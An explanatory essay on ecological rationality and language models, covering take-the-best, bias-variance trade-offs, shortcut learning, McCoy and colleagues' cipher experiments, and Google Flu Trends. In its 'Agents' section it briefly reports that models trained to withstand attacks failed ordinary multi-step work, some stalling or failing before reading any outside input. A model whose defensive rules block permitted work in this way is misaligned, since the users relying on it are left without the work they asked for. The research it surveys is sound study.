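# Ecological rationality and language models: when learned heuristics stop fitting their environment

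## Heuristics, environments and what it means for them to fit

Ecological rationality is a research programme in the psychology of decision-making. Its researchers judge a decision rule by how well it works in the environment where someone uses it, and not by logical consistency alone. Most of the rules they study are heuristics, which use only part of the available information. For example, a traveller might pick the restaurant with the longest queue. That rule works fairly well in a town where the locals eat out but poorly beside a coach park, so on the ecological view it is neither sound nor unsound in itself.

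Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, also pick up rules of this kind. They learn to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of text, and their decision rules form during that training without anyone writing them down. The rules suit the texts and tasks of training, but people then use the models in other settings. Psychologists spent decades developing a vocabulary for the same situation in humans, and most of it applies to language models, though some of it applies imperfectly.

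### Mind and environment

The programme grew out of the work of Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economic theory of the time assumed that people had complete information about their options, perfect foresight of the consequences, and the means to work out which option was best for them. Simon wanted a theory for creatures with less information and less computing power. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard.

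Cognitive limits were only half of Simon's theory. In a passage quoted in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996), he compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of a person's tasks, and the other is how much that person can compute. Someone who studies only the mind will find a collection of crude rules and no explanation of why they work as often as they do. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon made a similar point about an ant, a simple animal whose behaviour looks complex mostly because the ground it walks on is complex. He also warned against assuming that the environment begins at the skin. An organism's top speed or limited capacity to compute can be a fixed condition of its problem, and then it counts as part of the environment.

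Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception who was Simon's contemporary, worked out how to describe the environmental blade. An organism rarely observes the thing it needs to know about. It has cues, which are observable features that go along with that thing more or less reliably. A bird does not perceive the quality of a mate; it perceives patches of light and dark on its retina. Brunswik held that each cue has a measurable worth in a particular environment, which he called its ecological validity, and that psychologists should compare the use an organism makes of a cue with what the cue is worth there. (For the same reason he wanted experimenters to sample their test situations from the subject's natural surroundings.)

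In the 1990s the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, together with Peter Todd and other colleagues, joined these two lines of work into a programme. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, recalls that it needed a new name because defenders of classical rationality had taken over Simon's "bounded rationality" to mean optimisation under constraints, while the psychologists who catalogued cognitive biases used it to mean irrationality. Those psychologists, led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, compared people's judgements with the laws of logic and probability and attributed every discrepancy to a flaw in the person. Gigerenzer's group asked instead whether the discrepancy did people any harm in the settings where they make such judgements.

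Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, state the core thesis that a heuristic's success depends on how well it fits the relevant structures of its environment, and that no heuristic is rational or irrational in itself. The structures they list include how well the cues predict the outcome, how much data the decision-maker has seen, how far the cues duplicate one another, and how unequal their weights are. An environment in this sense is the set of situations in which someone uses a rule, including how the cues relate to outcomes and how often each situation occurs, which is easy to forget but matters a good deal.

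### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein built a small, fully known environment around questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. It contained the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city had a football team in the top league, lay on the Intercity railway line or had a university.

A cue helps only when it separates the two cities. Take all the pairs in which one city has a top-league team and the other does not, and count how often the city with the team is the larger. If R is the number of right inferences and W the number of wrong ones, then

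cue validity = R / (R + W).

The football cue has a validity of 0.87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, since the capital was larger than every other city on the list, but with only one capital, that cue separates just 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs. Being in the former East Germany has a validity of 0.51, which is little better than chance. These validities are specific to German cities. The football cue would be less valid in a country whose best clubs play in small towns, even if the person using it thought in exactly the same way.

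Take-the-best is the heuristic that the programme has studied most closely. In the form set out by Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, it has three parts:

1. Search: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop: end the search at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Decide: choose the option that has the positive value on that cue.

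If no cue separates the options, the person guesses. The 1996 version added a step before these, in which a person who has heard of only one of the two cities chooses that one. The rule never adds cues together, so weaker cues can't outweigh the cue that decides, however many there are.

A small example shows why this can work and how it can stop working. Two options, X and Y, have values on three cues, and each option's true score is the weighted sum of its cue values. The goal is to pick the option with the higher score.

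| Option | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Score with weights 4, 2, 1 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose X has only cue 1 and Y has only cues 2 and 3. Take-the-best checks cue 1 first and picks X because Y lacks that cue. With weights 4, 2 and 1, this is correct, and checking further could not change the answer because cues 2 and 3 together are worth only 3. If the weights become 1, 1 and 1 and the rule keeps its old cue order, it still picks X, but Y now has the higher score. The rule is the same in both cases, and only its fit to the environment has changed. Mismatch is the loss of fit that occurs when a rule learned in one environment is used in another.

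Gigerenzer calls cue weights noncompensatory when each exceeds the sum of all the weights after it, as 4 exceeds 2 + 1 and 2 exceeds 1. For such weights, take-the-best makes the same choice as any weighted sum that ranks the cues in the same order, but with much less effort.

Three yes-or-no cues allow eight different options and therefore 28 pairs. Under the old weights, take-the-best gets all 28 right. Under equal weights, six pairs are ties, and it gets 21 of the other 22 right, failing only on X against Y. If every pair is equally common, the change of weights lowers its accuracy from 100% to about 95%, which a user might never notice. On a test made up only of X against Y, its accuracy is zero. Both figures are correct, but they describe different environments because the pairs occur at different frequencies.

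Re-learning the cue order would not repair the rule either. With equal weights, all three cues have the same validity (11 right inferences for every wrong one, leaving ties aside), so no order is better than another. Putting cue 2 first corrects X against Y, but the rule then fails on 010 against 101. Counting the positive cues, which psychologists call tallying, gets all 22 right. So a mismatch can mean that a rule has an outdated setting or that a different type of rule is needed, and an observer who sees only the wrong answer cannot tell which.

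The favourable conditions are common in real data, at least in the sort that researchers collect. Gigerenzer reports an analysis by Özgür Şimşek of 51 natural data sets from fields including medicine, biology and business. Şimşek counted the comparisons in which at least one of three conditions held: noncompensatory weights, one option at least as good on every cue and better on some, or one option at least as good on every running total of the cues and ahead on some. Each condition guarantees that a one-reason rule agrees with a weighted sum. In half of the data sets, at least one condition held in 90% or more of the comparisons.

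### Why ignoring information can help

So far take-the-best has at most equalled a weighted sum. But a weighted sum needs weights, and estimating them from a limited sample introduces errors. Ignoring cues may therefore improve accuracy as well as save time.

Statisticians have a standard way to account for those errors. Imagine drawing many training samples of the same size from one environment and fitting the same kind of rule to each of them. For some new case the true average outcome is f. The fitted rules give somewhat different predictions p, and the average of those predictions is m. Then

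expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

The bias is m − f, the difference between the average prediction and the truth. The variance is the average of (p − m)², which measures how much predictions vary between training samples. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule could predict. The formula follows from writing the error in a single outcome as (f − m) + (m − p) + noise and squaring it. The cross-terms average to zero because p averages to m and the noise in a new case is independent of the training sample.

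Suppose one rule always predicts exactly 2 units too high, while another is right on average but its predictions have a variance of 9. Noise aside, the biased rule has an expected squared error of 4 and the unbiased one has 9. A rule with few adjustable parts can be biased and still have a lower expected error than an unbiased rule.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate this with the weather. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree, and therefore increasing flexibility, to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Higher-degree polynomials matched the 30 days they were fitted to more closely, but the error on other days fell only until degree 4 and then rose. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3. A degree-2 polynomial predicted temperatures there better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only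 the latter could match the true curve.

Take-the-best keeps variance low by estimating only the order of the cues, not their weights or the correlations between them. Across 20 prediction problems, it was right on new cases 71% of the time, compared with 69% for tallying and 68% for multiple regression, the usual statistical method for estimating weights. One of the problems was to predict which of two Chicago high schools would have the higher drop-out rate. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while the other two methods used 7.7. Its three-point lead over regression is small, but according to Gigerenzer and Brighton, experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 points worse.

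The same paper shows that ignoring information can help or hurt accuracy, depending on the environment. It compares take-the-best with a more laborious version that re-estimates the value of each remaining cue in light of the cues already checked. Take-the-best was less accurate than this version in an artificial environment with noncompensatory, uncorrelated cues, even though it has no bias there. It was more accurate in another environment, where every cue was as closely tied to the outcome as it could be and the cues differed only in how often they separated the options. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both cases. The formula above holds for squared error, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bias and variance no longer add up in this way when answers are scored simply as right or wrong. For choices between two options, the formula is therefore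 useful for understanding the reasoning but unreliable for calculating the error.

The formula has two consequences for language models. Variance shrinks as the sample grows, and a language model's training sample is enormous. Where the training data are dense, the usual justification for a crude rule is therefore weak, because the model could have learned a better one. The justification still holds where even a huge body of text contains only a few examples.

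The formula also assumes that the new cases come from the same environment as the training sample. Let the true average move from f to g after training. The bias becomes m − g, and further training data from the old environment only pull m closer to f, which is now the wrong target. More data of the old kind cannot cure a mismatch. (Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, on which complex models need a stable world and simple rules cope better with an unstable one, is a further claim that this formula does not settle.)

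### The four environments of a language model

In the German cities example, take-the-best was learned and used in a single environment. A language model passes through at least four, and talking about "the data" as if they were one causes a good deal of confusion.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, across a vast collection of documents. The situations are all the points at which a text could continue, the cues are any features of the words so far, and the right answer is whatever the writer put next. Such text reflects many regularities of human life. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) relies on these regularities when it uses language models to generate tasks with the natural statistics of human environments. It then tests whether people learn and decide as someone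 adapted to such tasks would.

In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks that carry a reward. The model now faces requests and assignments, and success means, for example, giving an answer that raters prefer or writing a program that passes its checks. A cue that predicted the next word well may not predict the reward, and a new cue may predict the reward very well but have little to do with what the developers wanted.

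The next environment is the test, usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. After it comes deployment, where nobody specifies in advance which situations users will bring. The frequencies of those situations shift and are known only afterwards, if at all. The model's learned parameters usually don't change between post-training and these two environments, which puts it in the same position as take-the-best after the change of weights. A language model has more room to adjust, because the text it is given changes what it does, but it learned how to adjust in training.

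A test score therefore measures how well a model's heuristics fit the test. Whether that fit carries over to deployment depends on how closely the test resembles deployment in its situations, frequencies and cue–outcome relations. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gave a range of models established rationality questionnaires from several fields and found a high overall level of rationality, especially in the larger models. The problems were short and tidy, and psychologists have discussed many of them in print for decades. The result leaves open how the same models choose when a problem is untidy and nobody has marked which facts matter.

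### Shortcuts

Machine-learning researchers reached a similar idea by studying errors. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many puzzling errors of 2010s neural networks, most of them image classifiers, came from what they called shortcuts. These are learned decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

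Their simplest demonstration is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but drops to random guessing when the shapes are moved to other positions, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. At least three rules solve the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on new pictures from the same source, so only pictures that differ from the training set in some systematic way can reveal which rule the network uses.

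The cases from practice have the same form. Networks that recognised cows on grass missed them on a beach. A system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's usual rate. Animals do this too. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences of colour, but the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

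In ecological terms, a shortcut is a learned heuristic that works on data like the training data and fails when an incidental feature of those data changes. The two research traditions describe similar rules but tend to judge them differently. Inferring a cow from grass is a defect to someone who wants a cow detector, but in an album of farm photographs the rule has high cue validity and takes little computation. Which features count as incidental depends on what the rule is for. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

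Later models also relied on misleading patterns. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) collects reports of language models that relied on word overlap between two sentences, the presence of a negation, or the position or style of an answer. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) assembles 124 misleading patterns from realistic questions about pictures and reports that even the best of 15 models that take in both images and text often fell for them. Because such a test consists of cases in which the pattern misleads, it can show that a model relies on the pattern, but, like the test made up of X against Y, it cannot by itself show how many errors a user will encounter.

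### Agents

A mismatch matters more when the language model is an agent, meaning that it works toward a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug may search the files, edit one, run the program, read the error message and try again.

Unlike an image classifier's answers, an agent's actions affect what it reads next, so the agent's own rule helps determine the environment in which that rule has to work. Suppose that in training a tool printed "done" only when it had finished, and an agent learned to move on at that word. This is a one-reason heuristic with a cue validity near 1 in training. If a new tool prints "done" even after a failed write, every later step builds on a file that does not exist. The initial error is no larger than one misclassified image, but it grows with each of those steps.

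There is evidence that post-training can supply such rules. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines models whose developers had trained them further to withstand attacks. Earlier research had found that, in single exchanges, models trained this way use shortcuts, reacting to a text's position, trigger words or subject area. Agents that work over many steps had more serious kinds of failure. Some lost basic competence, some broke down in loops of repeated attempts, and some failed at the first step, before they had read any result from outside. No hostile text could have reached the agent by that step, so a rule meant for attacks was operating in ordinary work.

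### Rule, environment and goal

Fit is how well a given rule serves a given goal in a given environment. Saying "the model is biased" does not precisely identify the rule, the goal or the environment. The word "bias" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. In the bias–variance formula, it is a neutral quantity that may be worth accepting. For Kahneman and Tversky, it is a departure from logic or probability. In public debate, it is usually a criticism.

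Suppose a model favours whichever item comes first in a list. On a multiple-choice test with shuffled answers, scored for accuracy, this rule is no better than guessing. On search results that a good search engine has sorted by relevance, the rule is sensible, because coming first has a respectable cue validity. If the sorted list instead contains job applicants and the goal is to give each of them an equal hearing, the rule fails again, and it would fail even if the order predicted performance perfectly. The environment changed between the first two cases, while it was mainly the goal that changed between the last two.

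Whether the X-ray system's heuristic fits likewise depends on the goal. Recognising the hospital works quite well for estimating how many of the scans from the system's original hospitals show pneumonia, but it doesn't help to decide which of two patients in the same ward is ill, even at one of those hospitals. Gigerenzer lists speed and the number of cues consulted as goals alongside accuracy, and he divides accuracy into the share of sick people a rule correctly identifies and the share of healthy people it wrongly flags as sick. A rule can therefore suit a clinic where missed cases are the main concern and be unusable for a screening programme where false alarms are.

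Of the three, the rule is the hardest to specify for a language model. Take-the-best fits in three lines, and anyone can work out what it will choose. Gigerenzer insists on formal models like this because people can use a vague label to explain any result afterwards, but not to predict one. "Position bias" is a vague label unless it specifies which positions the model favours, by how much, and which other cues override the preference. Researchers have to infer a language model's rule from its behaviour or inner workings, and, as with the stars and moons, several rules may give identical answers on everything that resembles the training data.

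## The view that training pressures predict a model's failures

Researchers can rarely write down the rule a language model follows, but they usually know a good deal about how its developers trained it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this knowledge is enough to predict where a model will make mistakes, before anyone has looked inside it or collected its errors. Autoregression means predicting the next word from the words so far, and the embers are the traces this training leaves when people use the model for something else.

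The group, which includes the Princeton psychologist Thomas Griffiths, borrowed the approach from biology and cognitive science. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, stores thousands of seeds each year and has to find them months later. Its relative the scrub jay relies much less on stored seeds. A biologist could predict from this, without knowing anything about either bird's brain, that the nutcracker has a better memory for places, and it does perform better in experiments on spatial memory.

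### From three factors to three predictions

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed rational analysis, a method that explains behaviour as a near-optimal response to a goal, an environment and computational limits. (The last two are roughly the blades of Simon's scissors.) McCoy and colleagues found a machine-learning counterpart for each factor. The goal corresponds to the training task, which for a language model is mainly next-word prediction, the environment to the training distribution, which is mostly internet text, and the computational limits to the neural network's architecture.

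People then use the model for translating, sorting or writing code, and a system shaped for one purpose may have features that suit another poorly. The human body has an example for each factor. The mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs, and the change of task to walking upright contributes to lower back pain. The taste for fatty food evolved where such food was scarce, and it became harmful when the environment changed and such food became cheap. The blind spot in each eye comes from the eye's architecture, specifically the way the optic nerve leaves the retina.

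A neural network trained on internet text should be sensitive to the statistics of word sequences in that text. From this the group derived three predictions:

1. Models do better on tasks that are common in the training text than on rare tasks of the same complexity.
2. Models do better when the correct output is a probable piece of text.
3. Models sometimes do better when the input is a probable piece of text, but this effect is weaker.

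Probability can be expected to matter when a model continues a story, but the view predicts that it also matters in deterministic tasks, such as reversing a list, where only one answer is right and its probability as English text should be irrelevant.

### How a probable wrong answer wins

The argument for this uses Bayes' rule. Given some input, a model trained on next-word prediction should produce the output with the highest probability given that input, and

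P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, or how well a candidate output accounts for the input. The second is the prior, or how probable that output is as text in general. In a deterministic task, the likelihood alone should determine the output, because it is zero for every output except the correct one. But a model learns its likelihoods from limited examples and probably won't get them exactly right. Several candidates then have nonzero likelihood, and the prior helps to choose between them.

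Take a message in rot-13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Suppose the message says "add a pinch of sale", so that its last word appears as "fnyr". The word "salt" would have appeared as "fnyg". A model with a fairly good but imperfect grasp of the cipher might find that the letters favour "sale" by 20 to 1. In ordinary text, however, "a pinch of salt" might be 100 times as common as "a pinch of sale". Multiplying the two ratios gives

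odds of "salt" over "sale" = (1/20) × 100 = 5.

The wrong word, "salt", wins by 5 to 1, although the evidence in the message clearly points to "sale". If the model knew the cipher better and the letters favoured "sale" by 200 to 1, "sale" would win by 2 to 1. If the cipher were unfamiliar and the letters favoured "sale" by only 2 to 1, "salt" would win by 50 to 1.

All three predictions follow from these two ratios. The probability of the output sets the prior. The frequency of the task affects how precise the likelihood is, since a model trained on few examples of a cipher will have an imprecise mapping from its letters to the ones they stand for. A rare input can also make the likelihood less precise, but neural networks usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones, so the group expected this third effect to be inconsistent. They claim that a model's behaviour should resemble that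 of a system that carries out this multiplication, not that the model itself does so.

In ecological terms, the prior is a cue, and often a valid one. If messages used words as often as ordinary text does, and the model could read the letters no better than this, choosing "salt" would be right five times out of six. The choice is poor only for someone who sends unusual messages or expects the model to apply the cipher exactly. McCoy and colleagues also note that the same tendency is useful for correcting typing errors.

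### The experiments

They tested the predictions on two OpenAI models, the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The eleven tasks included ciphers, acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplication and recalling the birthdays of public figures. They chose tasks on which the models would make some mistakes, since perfect scores would show no pattern of errors. Most of the tasks also have a simple procedure that works equally well on every variant. For example, someone who can decode a cipher by shifting letters back 13 places can also decode one by shifting them back 12.

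To vary the probability of sentences, the group started with 100 from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used another language model to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, making a medium-probability set. They then shuffled the words within those sentences to make a low-probability set, with sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Because language models read text in chunks larger than a letter, the group also checked that the models could spell. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so poor spelling can't explain its trouble with ciphers.

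The researchers paired a common version of a task with a rare one to vary the task's frequency. One such task was Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". Its variants differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel ("and" may become "andway", "anday" or "andhay").

GPT-4's accuracy in some of these comparisons was as follows.

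| What varied | Task | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task frequency | Translating into Pig Latin | most common variant: 42% | rare variant: 23% |
| Task frequency | Forming an acronym | from first letters: 76% | from second letters: 3% |
| Task frequency | Sorting words | alphabetical order: 80% | reverse order: 32% |
| Task frequency | Multiplying and adding | × 9/5, + 32: 33% | × 7/5, + 31: 0% |
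| Output probability | Decoding rot-13 | ordinary sentences: 51% | shuffled words: 13% |
| Output probability | Reversing the order of words | ordinary sentences: 97% | shuffled words: 53% |
| Input probability | Encoding into rot-13 | ordinary sentences: 21% | shuffled words: 11% |
| Input probability | Giving a birthday | often-mentioned people: 99% | rarely mentioned people: 23% |

The first of the two sums is common in text because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Input probability has its largest effect on the birthday task. The theory explains this by noting that nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the person must have appeared in the model's training data. Input probability made no statistically significant difference to GPT-4's performance on reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms.

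Rot-13 also allows a comparison of inputs with outputs. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting a letter by 13 places twice returns the original letter, which makes encoding and decoding the same operation. Yet GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences with 51% accuracy and encoded them with 21%. The difficulty of the operation can hardly explain this gap. The model did better when it had to produce English, which is probable text, than when it had to produce gibberish.

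A sharper test examined which wrong answers the models gave. The group changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one, then encoded the result in rot-13. When decoding, both models produced the likely word more often than the correct one. For example, a bridge "of their owl" became a bridge "of their own", and names "chanted" for security reasons became names "changed". GPT-4 had hardly learned to decode a shift of 10, and its answers for that shift often bore no relation to the message. It decoded one sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The formula predicts such answers when the likelihood carries almost no information and only the prior is left.

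These results strongly support the theory, because the general claim that GPT-4 was bad at ciphers would not have predicted "own" or Hamlet. But tests built to expose an effect are a poor guide to how often users met it, and few people encode shuffled words. McCoy and colleagues point out that a test made of natural sentences contains almost no improbable ones, so it could suggest that a model had mastered rot-13 when it had not.

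Asking the model how hard the questions were did not help either. The group put 15 questions of these kinds to the chat version of GPT-4, then asked it to rate the difficulty of each one it got wrong on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4 rated them all 1, the easiest.

### Counting tasks in a corpus

McCoy and colleagues estimated task frequencies from text, without using the models' errors. If poor performance had been their only evidence that a task was rare, the first prediction could never have failed. For the ciphers, they searched C4, a large public collection of web pages, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13", with every shift from 1 to 25. They read the results by hand to remove false matches, such as references to a gene called ROT2, and counted each document only once, however many of the phrases it contained.

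The most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and members of online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. It scored 82% with a shift of 1, 2% with a shift of 2 and 76% with a shift of 3, a pattern that no ordinary notion of difficulty explains.

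The phrase "in alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common in C4 as "in reverse alphabetical order", and GPT-4 was 48 percentage points more accurate at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse. For numbers, "in descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "in ascending order", and GPT-4 scored 80% and 82% on the two tasks. If reversing an order were hard in itself, GPT-4 should have shown a gap on numbers as well.

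The counts are rough, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so C4 has to stand in for it, and a page may mention a cipher without showing an example a model could learn from. Some counts are also small. In a second collection of text, the four Pig Latin variants appeared 68, 46, 26 and 8 times. One result doesn't fit the counts, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of forum posts and explanatory articles. That could well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and outsiders cannot check it without the data.

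### Later models

The scores above describe models from 2023 that were given only the question, with no room to work through it, and they don't show what current systems can do. The direction of the differences could still carry over to newer models.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, three models from other companies. In the main comparison, the probability of the output had a significant effect on accuracy in every combination of model and task except two. Gemini 1.0 decoded no ciphers, so its accuracy could not vary with probability, and Claude 3 formed rare and common acronyms about equally well. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned something closer to the general procedure, though its accuracy was still highest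 at a shift of 13. The same group later reran some of the tasks on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and found higher scores but the same trends (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*, 2024).

Evidence from models of 2025 and 2026 is less direct. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.1 texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, enciphered with a fixed but unknown letter substitution, and asked it to decipher them and translate them into English. GPT-5.1 consistently identified the original language as English. Its translations averaged 36 on a measure of overlap with a reference translation, when they should have approached 61 if it had undone the cipher. A strong prior would produce this kind of error, since English is the most common language on the internet. But breaking an unknown cipher is much harder than applying a known one, and without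 a matched set of English originals, the result can't show how much of the failure comes from probability.

Some deterministic tasks are still hard for language models. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on restoring scrambled expressions to their one correct order, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 35% in simplified Chinese and 10% in Korean. Because scores like these are low, the predictions can still be tested on newer models. The gap between the two languages does not test the predictions, because the languages differ in much more than how often their expressions appear in text.

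McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, so they would not treat a perfect score by a newer model as a refutation. They found that asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers considerably, but the differences in difficulty remained. They also expect a model that can write and run code to do well on most of their tasks. This position is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful to someone deciding whether to use a model, because the theory ranks situations by risk without estimating how large the risk is. The theory also becomes hard to test once a model gets nearly everything right. A model that made many mistakes on both common and rare variants, but did no better on the common ones, would count against it.

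### Other levels of analysis

Even when the predictions succeed, they don't identify the rule the model uses. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), by Ku, Campbell and colleagues including McCoy and Griffiths, places the approach within a larger scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr held that researchers can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. For a bird in flight, these are the laws of aerodynamics, the patterns of flapping and soaring, and the muscles and feathers.

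*Embers of Autoregression* works at the computational level. It reports that GPT-4 counted a list of 30 letters correctly 97% of the time but a list of 29 only 17% of the time. People write the number 30 more often than 29, so the training task explains why 30 should be the easier answer, but not how GPT-4 arrived at a number. The model might have counted and then drifted towards a round number, or it might have estimated the list's length without counting. These two methods could fail differently on a new kind of list, and only work at the other levels can distinguish them.

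Ku and colleagues recommend comparing a model's behaviour with the ideal solution and treating departures from it as clues. For example, the probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but they deviated systematically, much as people's do. Models that take in both pictures and text easily found an object with a unique feature, but did worse at finding one defined by a combination of features as the number of other objects grew. Word frequencies on the internet would not have led anyone to expect this result. Psychologists attribute the same pattern in people to interference between items processed at the same time, and this explanation may also hold for the models. Researchers can test such an explanation by altering a network's internal activity and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

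Some behaviour may also have no functional explanation. Ku and colleagues note that some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind have argued this about people. In the original paper, McCoy and colleagues say that explanations based on a system's goal can be incomplete or misleading, as critics of adaptationism have said in biology, and that an analyst may have the goal wrong. They therefore want every prediction tested.

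Their own data include errors that the pull towards probable text does not explain. When GPT-4 decoded one message with a shift of 2, it turned "decision" into "decryption", a much rarer word. The model was probably relying on the wrong part of its input, the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding.

The experiments are consistent with next-word prediction as the cause of these failures, but they do not rule out other causes. McCoy and colleagues observe that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably be sensitive to the frequency of tasks. Their analysis also leaves out post-training. They conjectured that next-word prediction shapes a model more than post-training does because it lasts much longer, but they did not test this. The conjecture is least secure for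 models trained for a long time on rewarded tasks. A full analysis of those models would also need the frequencies of the rewarded tasks, which developers seldom publish.

The group chose tasks for their simplicity and left open whether the same effects matter in practical work. The method would be hard to apply to agents, even with access to the training data. A researcher can estimate how common rot-13 is by searching the data for its name, but has no equivalent phrase for finding cases where a tool reports success after a failed write.

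## The view that simple rules suit unstable environments better than complex models

McCoy and colleagues use how developers trained a model to predict where it will fail, while Gigerenzer asks whether a complex model suits the situation in which someone wants to use it. According to his stable-world principle, complex models do well where the future resembles the past, and simple rules can match or beat them where it does not.

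Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, contrasts stable, well-defined problems such as chess and Go with ill-defined situations that can change in unexpected ways. The rules of chess will be the same next year, so every recorded game remains good evidence, but a flu virus mutates and people change how they respond to it. He returned to the subject in *AI in an uncertain world* (2024), a reply to a review of his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*. The notes to his interview with El Podcast list translation, alongside chess, as an area where AI works. In Fractal's interview, *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he advises anyone considering an AI application to judge first whether the situation is stable and, if it is uncertain, to avoid current AI and solve the problem themselves.

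Gigerenzer calls his two case studies, on flu and on criminal reoffending, an existence proof. One good example is enough to prove that a simple rule can outperform a complex model, but advising people to avoid complex models in uncertain situations requires more evidence. He would have to show that simple rules usually do better in those situations and that people can recognise them beforehand.

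### Held-out data and new populations

Gigerenzer and his colleagues also want a harder test. Developers usually shuffle their data, fit the model to one part and score it on the rest. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) call this out-of-sample testing in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. This reveals when a model has only memorised its training cases. But both parts of the data come from the same population, with the same relations between cues and outcomes, so a shortcut that works in one part will work in the other. In an out-of-population test, the new cases come from a later year, another region or some other population, and they can include events that never occurred in the training data.

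Testing the pneumonia detector on scans from new hospitals, outside the population it was trained on, revealed that it relied on a shortcut. But such a test can be too easy if the new population resembles the old one, as happened with Google Flu Trends, an example Gigerenzer often uses.

### The Google Flu Trends comparison

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate what percentage of visits to American doctors were for flu. Its engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them in a weighted sum. They fitted the sum to data from 2003 to 2007 and checked it on data from 2007 to 2008, where its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the weekly figures of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The data in this check were later than the training data, and the model passed. (Correlation is also a forgiving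 measure. Predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.)

Google's model missed the 2009 swine flu, which broke out in summer, when flu was rare in the training data. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) report in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that Google then raised the number of variables to about 160, and that the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, sometimes by more than half. After two more revisions, Google closed the service in 2015.

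Katsikopoulos and colleagues, with Gigerenzer among them, compared it with a rule that uses a single number. The recency heuristic predicts that this week's percentage will equal the most recent one the CDC has published:

prediction for week t = CDC figure for week t − 1.

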